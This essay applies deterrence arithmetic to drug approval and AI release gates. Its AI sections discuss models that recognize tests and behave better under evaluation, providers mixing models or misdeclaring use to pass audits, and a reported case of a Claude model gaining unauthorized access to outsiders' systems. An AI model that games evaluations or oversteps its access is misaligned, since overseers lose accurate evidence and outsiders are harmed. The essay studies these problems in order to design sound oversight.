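The third rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice. Bates and colleagues include it because the agency sometimes approves drugs on evidence this weak. It approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial gave a statistically significant result and another did not.

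They warn that looser rules, such as those Isakov and colleagues recommend, could make useless drugs worth testing in the more profitable markets.

### Why the estimates disagree

All the estimates depend on the ratio c/b, so they disagree because they use different numbers to calculate it. The table compares them. For the two estimates from Hossain and colleagues, the table leaves out the cost per patient, about $130,000. Including it would add roughly another percentage point if the smallest trial had 300 patients.

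| Estimate | Cost | Benefit | Size that just deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetenov, average phase 3 trial | | 6.7 times the cost | 15% |
| Bates and colleagues, typical drug | $50 million | $1 billion to $10 billion | 5% to 0.5% |
| Bates and colleagues, blockbuster | $50 million | $100 billion | 0.05% |
| Hossain and colleagues, cancer drug | $648 million | $5 billion | 13% |
| Hossain and colleagues, heart drug | $141 million | $3.56 billion | 4% |
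| Shi and colleagues, ineffective drug | $200 million | $800 million | 25% |

Part of the difference comes from whether the calculation uses an average trial or an unusually cheap one. Bates and colleagues review estimates of phase 3 testing costs that range from a median of $20 million in direct costs to a mean of $291 million. They suspect that some of the high averages leave out cheaper trials. For a drug worth $5 billion, the deterrent size is 5.8% if the trial costs $291 million and 0.4% if it costs $20 million.

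Bates and colleagues use a trial cost of $50 million because bad applicants prefer cheap trials. Tetenov's 15% error rate is right for a company that runs a trial of average cost, but it would be much too high for a company that could run one for $20 million.

Profits vary even more than costs. According to Shi and colleagues, a typical successful new drug sells $500 million to $1 billion a year when under patent, while the cancer drug Keytruda sold over $25 billion in 2023. A test strict enough for Keytruda would be far stricter than necessary for most drugs.

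Hossain and colleagues' fixed costs include research and development, much of which a company has already paid for by the time it plans a phase 3 trial. Suppose a company has spent $600 million on a cancer drug when early trials convince it that the drug doesn't work. Approval would be worth $5 billion, and the final trial costs $50 million. If the test approves ineffective drugs 13% of the time, running the trial would bring in $650 million on average. The company can't recover the $600 million by skipping the trial, so only the $50 million can deter it, and the deterrent size is 1%.

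Past spending gives some evidence about the benefit of approval. Bates and colleagues reason that approved drugs must, on average, earn at least what it costs to develop a successful drug. Estimates of that cost range from $161 million to $4.54 billion. High development costs therefore suggest a large b and a strict test. Hossain and colleagues instead include the same costs in c, which makes the test looser.

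On the other hand, Hossain and colleagues understate the deterrent size by using a drug's revenue as the benefit, because a company also has to pay to make and sell the drug. If the company kept only half of the $5 billion, the deterrent size for the cancer drug would rise from 13% to 26%.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the 5% level is about right for drugs with median revenues, and that 10% to 20% would suit cancer drugs that bring in around $5 billion. This supports current practice less than it appears to, because their 5% is the chance that a borderline drug passes a single one-sided test. The FDA's traditional rule gives such a drug a 0.0625% chance, one-eightieth as high, so by their calculation the rule is much too strict for a typical drug.

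### Long shots with large prizes

Shi and colleagues apply their limit on the false discovery rate to the same three rules. They assume that a trial costs $200 million and that an ineffective drug would earn at most $800 million, because its weaknesses would limit its sales. Under these assumptions, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses money under every rule, but a company that is unsure may still apply, because an effective drug could earn up to $50 billion.

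The table gives the largest share of approved drugs that could be ineffective if companies are risk-neutral. The 2.5% row applies the same formula to a single trial at the usual significance level.

| Size of test | Effective drug earns $1 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625% | 0.25% | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 39% | 56% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 78% | 87% |
| 5% | 20% | 89% | 94% |

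With a $25 billion prize and a 2.5% test, a company breaks even if it believes its drug has just a 0.7% chance of working. The share of bad approvals comes close to the limits in the table only if nearly all applicants have drugs with about that low a chance. Risk aversion lowers the limits, but not by much when the test is loose. For the most risk-averse companies that Shi and colleagues consider, each with $5 billion to invest, the limit for a 5% test and a $25 billion prize is still 78%.

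Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might consider looser tests for less lucrative drugs. This is compatible with Bates and colleagues' warning, which concerns the most profitable drugs.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA announced a new default, under which one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad headed its center for biological products.

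The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft from June, describes two ways to meet this standard. A company can combine one trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Without such evidence, it needs a "highly persuasive" trial, and the early research that justified the trial may then be enough confirmation. The FDA may still recommend a second trial, for example if the first leaves out age groups that would use the drug.

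The agency already approved many drugs on the basis of one trial. The news site BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had a single pivotal trial (one intended to support approval). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, finds that from 2017 onward approvals were most often based on one study. The trade journal AJMC expects the new default to matter mainly for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases often needed only one trial before. Common diseases also offer some of the largest markets, where bad applications are hardest to deter.

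Legal experts in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* say it is unclear whether the agency can ignore the two-trial standard altogether. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the draft could make the FDA justify any demand for a second trial.

The new default greatly lowers the profit at which useless drugs become worth testing. Suppose each trial costs $50 million. Under the two-trial rule, a company with a useless drug would run the trials one after the other and give up if the first failed, as it would 97.5% of the time. The company would spend $51.25 million on average and break even if approval were worth $82 billion. With a single trial at the 2.5% level, it would break even at $2 billion. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal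 trial at $30 million to $150 million, so the break-even value for a single trial would be $1.2 billion to $6 billion.

The true break-even benefit may be higher, because a result that barely passes may not count as highly persuasive. The FDA also wants a meaningful outcome, support from secondary outcomes and broadly consistent results across groups of patients. Bates and colleagues cite a study of single-trial approvals from 2012 to 2016, excluding cancer and rare diseases, in which every drug had a p-value below 0.005. If the FDA required a two-sided p-value below 0.005, a useless drug would have a 0.25% chance of passing, and the break-even benefit would be $20 billion.

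Confirmatory evidence does less to lower a useless drug's chance of approval. The FDA wants companies to discuss this evidence before the trial starts, so they have a good idea by then whether it will be enough. If only one useless drug in ten has suitable evidence, fewer companies can try, but each still has a 2.5% chance of passing the trial.

Prasad and Makary acknowledge that a second trial cuts false positives among inert substances from 250 to 6 in 10,000. They consider this less important now because developers understand how their drugs work and can measure early biological effects. That reasoning describes the drugs companies chose to test when they usually expected to need two trials. Prasad and Makary also expect "a surge in drug development" in response to the change, so they accept that the pool of applications depends on the rule. It is uncertain whether the additional drugs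 will be promising or unlikely to work.

The draft also lets the FDA vary the significance level. The agency may require a stricter level than 2.5% when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, which should discourage applications for such drugs if the agency can recognize them. It may accept a looser level depending on how severe and rare the disease is, whether other treatments exist, and how large a trial is feasible. The draft does not list the company's costs or expected profits as factors. Drugs for rare diseases often bring in little revenue, so a looser test for them may still deter bad applications. Severity is a less reliable sign of low revenue, since a drug for a deadly cancer can earn billions.

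### How much could a useless drug earn?

These calculations mostly assume that a useless drug, once approved, earns as much as an effective one, and they ignore later losses from withdrawal or insurers' refusal to pay, for example. With one $50 million trial at the 2.5% level, such losses deter the application if they bring the useless drug's average earnings after approval below $2 billion. For a drug that would otherwise earn $10 billion, that means losing more than 80% of its earnings.

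Hossain and colleagues think losses of that size are likely for the largest drugs, since the market and later monitoring would generally expose a drug that did not work. If Shi and colleagues are right that an ineffective drug earns at most $800 million, a single trial deters companies from applying with drugs they know don't work, as long as the trial costs more than $20 million. But the $800 million is an assumption rather than a measurement of what ineffective drugs have earned. The FDA says it is introducing the one-trial default alongside a program to collect better data on products after approval. If that program exposes useless drugs quickly, it could replace some of the deterrence the second trial provided.

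Lawsuits and safety reviews are better at deterring harmful drugs than useless ones. The FDA must find that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which stops some drugs that pass their effectiveness trials by luck. But an inert pill has few side effects to find and gives patients little reason to sue over injuries. The safety review can still make a bad application more expensive, because the FDA may require a larger or longer trial to collect enough safety data.

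The FDA's discretion can make a bad application less or more attractive. If the agency refused half of the useless drugs that passed a single trial, the break-even benefit would double to $4 billion. Leniency has a larger effect, because useless drugs fail far more often than they pass. Under the two-trial rule, a useless drug has a 4.9% chance of a split result like Aduhelm's. If companies expected the FDA to approve one in ten drugs with such results, a useless drug's total chance of approval would rise from 0.0625% to 0.55%, and the break-even benefit for $50 million of testing would fall from $80 billion to about $9 billion.

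Companies may find it hard to predict what the FDA will do. Bates and colleagues cite research suggesting that the agency has no consistent standard when it applies its criteria flexibly. A critic in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* calls the one-trial policy inconsistent with recent rejections in which the agency asked for more evidence.

### Do companies test drugs they expect to fail?

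The calibrations show when testing a useless drug would be profitable, but they are not direct evidence that companies do it. A company with several candidates would normally spend its money on the best one, even if a worse one would also be profitable. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence about the new default, because such a test would almost never have been profitable under the two-trial rule.

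A looser rule can let in many ineffective drugs even if no company ever tests one that it knows to be useless. Suppose approval is worth $1 billion whether or not the drug works, each trial costs $50 million, and an effective drug passes a trial 90% of the time. If approval requires passing two trials, and a company gives up after failing the first, it breaks even when its drug has a 6.6% chance of working. If all applicants were at this break-even point and judged their chances correctly, about 1% of approved drugs would be ineffective. If approval requires only one trial, the break-even chance falls to 2.9%, and about 49% of the drugs approved from companies at that point would be ineffective. Under the one-trial rule, a company certain that its drug was useless would still lose $25 million on average by testing it.

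## When an error rate can be guaranteed for an AI system

A drug trial starts by assuming that the drug doesn't work, so a test with a 5% error rate approves at most 5% of useless drugs. Many tests of AI systems start by assuming that the system is safe. Evaluators look for dangerous behavior, and the developer releases the system if they find none. A 5% error rate in such a test limits how often the developer holds back a safe system by mistake, but not how often it releases an unsafe one because the evaluators missed the danger.

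### What the test assumes at the start

Suppose a system counts as unsafe if it fails on 5% or more of its tasks. Under a strict gate, the null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, and it passes only if the results show a failure rate below 5%. Under a lenient gate, the null hypothesis is that the system is as safe as an older one that fails on 1% of tasks, and it passes unless the results show a higher rate. Both gates use the 5% significance level. The table shows how often a system that fails on exactly 5% of tasks would pass each gate.

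| Tasks in the test | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 74% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 43% |
| 200 | 2.6% | 6.2% |

With 20 tasks, even a perfect score can't show that the failure rate is below 5%, so no system passes the strict gate. Most unsafe systems pass the lenient gate, because 20 tasks are too few to prove that they are unsafe. If approval is worth ten times the cost of testing, the owner of this system doesn't apply at the strict gate but does apply at the lenient one when the test is short.

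A search for danger can still work as a strict test if the regulator first defines "unsafe" and then makes the search long enough. A system that produces harmful output on a share p of prompts gives n clean results with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that requiring 299 clean results keeps the false approval rate below 5% for systems that produce harmful output on 1% of prompts. By the same arithmetic, *CORE-RL* (2026) finds that about 45 clean runs rule out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence.

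Detecting rare harms requires far longer tests. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is long enough to detect a 1% harm rate, but a system that does harm on one prompt in a thousand would pass it without a failure 59% of the time. Detecting a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts.

Skilled attackers can test a system with far fewer attempts, provided their attacks succeed much more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attack works on an unsafe system 90% of the time and on a safe one 10% of the time. If the regulator approves systems that withstand two independent attempts, an unsafe system passes 1% of the time and a safe one 81%. If the attack worked on safe systems 85% of the time, they would pass only about 2% of the time, and the test would be almost useless despite the attack's high success rate.

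### Requirements that a mixture of models can meet

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* puts the burden of proof on the provider, as the strict gate does. The null hypothesis is that the provider is non-compliant. An entry fee replaces the trial cost, so the deterrent size is the fee divided by the most a provider can earn. The regulator can query the system but can't inspect how it works, so a provider's type is the probability distribution of its test results.

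The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to stay out and every compliant one to enter. The paper proves that some menu of profit licenses achieves both aims if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also in the set.

Convexity matters because randomizing between two noncompliant models can produce a compliant system. Suppose the regulator requires a failure rate below 5% in both English and Spanish. Model A never fails in English but fails 6% of the time in Spanish, and model B does the reverse, so neither complies. A provider that sends each request to A or B with equal probability fails 3% of the time in each language, so it complies.

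With a license based on a single test result, the mixed service's average earnings are halfway between those of A and B. If the fee is $10 million and the mixed service would earn $12 million on average, A or B must also earn at least $12 million on average. So the regulator can't make entry profitable for the mixed service without making it profitable for at least one of the two models it wanted to exclude.

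The set must also be closed, meaning it includes its borderline cases. If a failure rate of exactly 5% counted as compliant, any license that made entry profitable at 5% would also make it profitable at a very slightly higher rate.

When the set is closed and convex, a standard theorem in geometry guarantees that, for each compliant provider, the regulator can score the results in a way that gives that provider a higher average than any non-compliant provider. The regulator can then rescale these scores into a license that, on average, earns this provider more than the fee and earns non-compliant providers no more than the fee.

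A limit on a single average, such as the overall failure rate, meets the condition, because mixing two systems that exceed the limit gives a third that also exceeds it. Checklists usually don't meet it, because a provider is non-compliant if it misses any item, and a mixture of providers that miss different items may miss none. Rules about accuracy for the worst-served group have the same problem.

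The paper offers regulators two ways around this, each with a drawback. They can treat every mixture of non-compliant providers as non-compliant. In the language example, the two failure rates would then have to add up to less than 5%, which would also exclude a single model that fails 3% of the time in each language. Or they can replace the checklist with a weighted average. A 5% limit on the average of the two rates would admit a model that never fails in English but fails 9% of the time in Spanish.

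The condition is less restrictive when the regulator can collect many independent results. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) gives an example in which one machine always produces the same unknown number between 0 and 1, while another produces a new random number each time. It takes two observations to tell the machines apart.

The same is true of the two languages. Suppose the regulator tests 1,000 requests in each and allows at most 38 failures per language. The mixed service passes about 88% of the time, while A and B almost never pass. Any service that fails 5% or more of requests in either language has less than a 5% chance of passing. The test still rejects some compliant services. A service just under the 5% limit in both languages passes only about 0.2% of the time, because it needs an unusually low number of failures in both.

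It is also debatable whether mixing evades the rules. The paper treats it as evasion because the provider hasn't improved either model. But users of the mixed service do get a 3% failure rate in both languages, so if the regulator cares only about failure rates, the provider has met the requirement legitimately.

### Three small experiments

The paper tests these ideas in three experiments. In the first, a simulation with three possible results, the regulator bans three distributions. Each gives two of the results a 35% chance and the remaining one a 30% chance. A provider picks among the three distributions at random, which makes every result equally likely. The regulator grants the provider a profitable license if it compares the provider with each banned distribution separately, but if it also bans all mixtures of them, it grants no profitable license and the provider stays out.

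The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well using the background alone. The researchers trained one model with the ordinary method, which tends to produce this shortcut, and another with a method that improves results on the group where a model does worst. The entry fee was 15 and the cap on earnings was 250, which corresponds to a test of size 6%. The second model's license grew to the cap, mainly because of its results on birds with unusual backgrounds. The ordinary model never earned back its fee.

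This is a favorable case for the regulator, which defined non-compliance as the ordinary model itself, mixed with random guessing. A regulator would rarely know a non-compliant provider's behavior so precisely. A different model that relied on backgrounds might fall outside the definition.

The third experiment simulates providers that approve one group of people more often than another, with a limit of 0.6 on the gap between the two approval rates. The regulator pairs one person from each group and checks how often the two decisions differ, rather than listing the unfair distributions. This overstates the gap because decisions also differ by chance. With approval rates of 10% and 60%, the gap is 0.5, but the decisions differ 58% of the time. A provider with these rates complies with the rule but may stay out because it has so little to gain. Providers took part once the gap fell to about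 0.45.

None of the experiments involves a language model or a real company deciding whether to enter a market. They show that the licenses can work when the regulator has set up the problem correctly, but they don't test whether a regulator could do that in practice.

### Systems that behave differently under test

All these guarantees depend on the system behaving the same way in the test as in use. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI system may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

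A system that fails 10% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of passing the 59-task test, which allows no failures, so applying is profitable only if approval is worth about 500 times the cost of the test. If the same system fails only 1% of the time when it recognizes a test, it has a 55% chance of passing, and applying is profitable once approval is worth about 1.8 times the cost, even though the test's nominal size is still 5%.

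deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates this effect for a longer test with 400 tasks, of which the system may fail 11. A system at the 5% safety limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The calculation assumes that the system fails 60% less often on tasks it recognizes as part of a test. The table shows how often unsafe systems pass.

| Share of test tasks recognized | True failure rate 6% | True failure rate 8% | True failure rate 10% |
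|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 33% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| All | 74.3% | 37.1% | 12.2% |

Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem, because it only measures the system's behavior under test more precisely. The system that fails 1% of the time under test passes the 59-task test 55% of the time and the 400-task test 99.9% of the time.

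The 60% figure is an assumption, and research on real models is mixed. Leading models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

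A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, finds that recognition and behavior can diverge substantially. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a difference in compliance of more than 1%. It also cites work in which models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as usual.

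Even so, a regulator can't assume that the effect is small for the system it is testing. A provider that profits from passing has a reason to train its system to do well on anything that looks like a test. Evaluators may also be unable to tell whether a good result is genuine. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned the evaluation so often.

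### Auditing real use

deVadoss proposes drawing the test from real requests so that there is nothing for the system to recognize. Before the requests arrive, the auditor chooses at random which ones to check. It publishes the list in sealed form, using a cryptographic method that hides the choice and prevents the auditor from changing it later. The system then handles all the requests as usual. Afterwards, the auditor judges the chosen ones and opens the list.

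The system can't behave better on the audited requests, because it has no information about which ones they are. Its failure rate is therefore the same on average in the audit as in use, and the chance that a system with a 6% failure rate passes the 400-task test is again only 0.2%. The same sample can be used to score evaluators' earlier predictions of the failure rate.

The method requires someone independent to judge the results, since a provider that controlled the judging could record failures as successes. While working, the system must also be unable to detect the judging.

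The audit needs real requests, which arrive only once people are using the system, so it suits a limited release or the renewal of an approval better than a first approval. It also exposes real users to the failures it counts, which is acceptable for a wrong answer about a bus timetable but not for help with a weapon.

Before release, evaluators can try to make their tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) forecasts how often models will misbehave, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The data leave out business customers and coding agents, so they provide little evidence about those uses. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a test can include suspicious tasks. If the same tasks occur in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion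 there, so the test results should still apply.

### Misdeclared use

An error rate applies to a particular mix of tasks, and the provider often knows that mix better than the regulator. Suppose half of a system's real work is easy, with a 1% failure rate, and half is hard, with an 11% failure rate, so the system fails 6% of the time overall. If the provider declares that 90% of the work is easy and the auditor draws tasks accordingly, the failure rate in the test is only 2%. The system's chance of passing the 400-task test rises from 0.2% to 89%.

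deVadoss's remedy is to compare the declaration with actual use after approval and charge a penalty based on the squared differences. In 500 simulated deployments, providers with no penalty to fear declared the most favorable mix they could, and unsafe systems won approval 46% of the time. When the weight on the penalty was ten times the value of approval, this fell to 0.2%, about the same as with honest declarations. No finite penalty makes every declaration exactly honest, because a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing, but it also gains the provider very little.

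The penalty, as deVadoss defines it, also falls on honest providers because it compares the declared shares with each individual request. A request is either easy or hard, so it can't match a declared mix of half easy and half hard. In the example, an honest provider would pay five times the value of approval on average, so it would never apply. The regulator could avoid this by charging only for the gap between the declared shares and the shares it observes over many requests. An honest provider would then pay almost nothing, and the charge for exaggerating would stay the same.

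An honest mix can still hide a group that the system serves badly. Suppose 1% of users face a 15% failure rate and everyone else faces 2%. The overall rate is about 2.1%, and the system passes the 400-task test 85% of the time. deVadoss calculates that an auditor sampling users at random would need about 31,200 tasks to check that group separately. A regulator that can identify the group's members in advance could sample them directly.

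Approval also applies only to the version the auditor tested. A new model, prompt or tool can change the failure rate, so deVadoss would void the approval whenever the provider changes any of these. Frequent changes therefore require frequent tests. In a simulation of 24 successive versions, some exactly at the safety limit, testing each at the 5% level led to at least one false approval 23% of the time. Halving the permitted error rate with each new version reduced this to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions were approved.

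Automated tests may also cost very little to repeat, so the regulator may have to charge a fee for each test to keep deterring bad applications.

### Paying a provider to keep its promises

A provider can also change its system without telling anyone, for example by sending requests to a cheaper model. Inspectors may find this hard to prove, because even a good model sometimes gives poor answers. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies how a client can use payment to prevent such changes. In this setting, the provider hides what it does after the agreement, rather than the quality of a product it already has.

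Paying a provider for each success can fail when the client may leave at any time. Velasevic and colleagues use coding benchmark data on two models. Claude Opus 4.1 solves 61% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 50%, but Opus costs 3.4 times as much to run. If the client leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. Opus takes about 1.6 attempts on average to succeed and Sonnet takes two, so using Opus costs the provider about 2.7 times as much for the same income.

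Paying the provider only if every task succeeds also doesn't work, for the opposite reason. A client that leaves after the first failure never pays anything, so the provider might as well use the cheaper model.

The contract that needs the smallest maximum payment is a hypothesis test. The client pays a fixed sum if the results so far are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. The sum must be large enough that the provider gains nothing by cheating, no matter when the client leaves.

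In a simplified version with exactly 50 tasks, the client pays if at least 28 succeed, which happens about 81% of the time with Opus and 24% with Sonnet. Switching to Sonnet reduces the provider's chance of payment by 57 percentage points, so to deter the switch, the payment has to be at least about 1.8 times what the provider would save.

In this contract the null hypothesis is that the provider has kept its promise, so the error rate α limits how often an honest provider goes unpaid. In the 50-task example, that happens 19% of the time. If the client uses the threshold for α = 5% to protect the provider, it has to pay whenever at least 22 tasks succeed. An honest provider then goes unpaid only about 0.5% of the time, but one that switches to Sonnet is still paid 84% of the time. To deter switching, the payment must rise to about 6.4 times the saving. A lower error rate therefore makes cheating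 harder to deter here, although it makes bad applications less profitable when the null hypothesis is that the product is bad.

To calculate the best contract, the client needs to know how often each model succeeds. Without this information, it can test the results against a promised success rate, usually at a higher price. Velasevic and colleagues designed one contract to deter switching from a newer Claude model to a single cheaper alternative, and found that it also deterred switching to every other Claude model on the leaderboard. A contract designed against one alternative isn't guaranteed to deter the others. The client must also have enough bargaining power to set the terms.

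## Whether AI deployment gates should fix error rates or report posteriors

The companies that build the leading AI models also run most of the gates those models pass before release. In its safety framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research, and sets thresholds at which it must take extra precautions. Outside evaluators test some models and review some of the companies' reasoning, and governments are starting to add requirements.

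### Verdicts in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses its own models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In one part, it argues that misalignment, meaning goals or behavior the developer did not intend, is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. It divides the argument into eight claims and grades most of them in words. For example, it considers severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and if such misalignment exists, it considers itself "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

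Readers can interpret these words quite differently. Someone who reads them as 1% and 75% will calculate a 0.25% chance that such misalignment exists and nothing stops the harm. Someone who reads them as 8% and 55% will get 3.6%, about fourteen times as much.

Outside evaluators also give verdicts in words. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on what the model could do, but the tasks were too easy. METR still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use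 internally.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them and to repeat it after a substantial modification. These duties don't apply until December 2027. deVadoss points out that the Act doesn't specify how confident an assessor must be, how long the result holds, or what share of certified systems may be unacceptable.

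In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would give the government the final decision on releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems that improve their own successors, and a slower pace for the industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing. The government could block a release that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". The principles, as Stanton reports them, don't set an unacceptable probability of harm or a limit on how often the tests may pass a dangerous model.

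In none of these cases does the main conclusion come with a false approval rate or a numerical posterior.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was the best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

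That last doubt concerns the error rate that matters at a gate. Suppose an assessment rates 95% of low-risk models and 60% of high-risk models as low-risk. If 10% of all models are high-risk, a low-risk rating reduces the probability that a model is high-risk only from 10% to about 6.6%. If release depended on the rating, a developer with a dangerous model would have a 60% chance of passing. The 60% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.

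METR's other reviews have a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with an Anthropic sabotage report mainly about the alignment assessment's sensitivity (how likely it was to detect a problem). In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by evidence that is unavailable at a deployment gate because it appears only after release, including the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

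Judgments like these can use information that no fixed test would include. An evaluator who learns that a model is too weak to carry out an attack has good reason to worry less, even if the alignment tests were poor. But neither developers nor the public can tell in advance how likely a dangerous model is to pass.

### A $5 million test and a $1 billion release

Suppose testing a new AI system costs its developer $5 million and release is worth $1 billion. The deterrence condition then allows a false approval rate of at most 0.5%. If the regulator considers a system unsafe when it fails on 1% or more of tasks, it can meet this limit by approving only systems that complete 528 tasks without a failure. A system with exactly a 1% failure rate passes this test 0.496% of the time, so its developer would earn slightly less on average than the $5 million cost of testing and does not apply.

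With the usual 5% error rate, 299 tasks would be enough. But an unsafe system's chance of passing would then be worth nearly $50 million, ten times the cost of the test.

The table shows the effect of increasing the value of a release, assuming that testing costs $5 million regardless of the number of tasks and that a single failure leads to refusal.

| Value of release | Size that deters | Tasks without a failure | Chance that a system with a 0.1% failure rate passes | Fee that would make a 5% test sufficient |
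|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 299 | 74% | $0 |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 528 | 59% | $45 million |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 757 | 47% | $495 million |
| $100 billion | 0.005% | 986 | 37% | about $5 billion |

Each tenfold increase in value requires only 229 more tasks. Many systems that are ten times safer than the limit fail the stricter tests, but the regulator can pass more of them by running more tasks and allowing some failures. With about 1,410 tasks and up to five failures allowed, the size is still 0.5%, and a system with a 0.1% failure rate passes more than 99% of the time. If tasks are cheap to run and score, an AI regulator can set much lower error rates than a drug regulator can.

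### Which delays count as a cost?

Most of the cost of a slow review should be subtracted from b, not added to c, because the developer loses sales to the delay only if its system is approved. If the $1 billion comes in evenly over a year, a two-month review reduces b by about $167 million, to $833 million. The permitted size then rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, even though the delay may cost the developer far more than the test itself.

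A delay raises c, the cost of applying, if the developer bears the cost of the delay whether or not the system passes. If keeping engineers and computers idle during the review costs $45 million, and applying otherwise costs $5 million, the total is $50 million. A 5% test then deters bad applications for a $1 billion release, because a 5% chance of $1 billion is worth no more than the cost of applying.

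The developer must also be able to avoid the cost by not applying. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before using it in research to improve future models, and has postponed training its next model from November to January. These delays may make the models safer, but they don't make it less profitable to apply with a bad model, because Anthropic bears them whether or not it seeks approval to release one.

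### Why a stricter test may not be enough

The figure of 986 tasks for a $100 billion release depends on the test having the error rate the regulator calculated. An error rate as low as 0.005% is hard to believe, because the model might recognize the test and behave better than usual, or the scoring might contain a mistake.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test has a flaw that lets an unsafe system pass, however many tasks the regulator adds. The developer of an unsafe system then has at least a 1% chance of approval. If the release is worth $1 billion to the developer, that chance is worth $10 million, twice the cost of testing. If the release is worth $100 billion, the chance is worth $1 billion.

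The regulator can correct for such a flaw with a fee or a later penalty, because both work even when the test's real error rate is above the nominal one. If unsafe systems might pass 1.5% of the time, a fee of $10 million deters applications for the $1 billion release. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* mentions a version in which the provider starts with a credit and pays penalties that depend on the evidence. A non-compliant provider stays out if its average penalty is at least as large as the credit.

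These sums are hard to estimate for the largest releases. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic was expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. A regulator can't work out b for a single model from that figure. If it guesses $10 billion and the true value is $100 billion, the fee for a 5% test will be about $4.5 billion too low.

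### What developers know

Fixed error rates make most sense if developers know much more than the regulator. Developers clearly have more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but before publication Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

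Having more information doesn't mean that developers know whether their models are safe. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems. It happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR that an earlier search had missed. A rule that deters developers from submitting systems they know to be bad doesn't address problems they haven't found.

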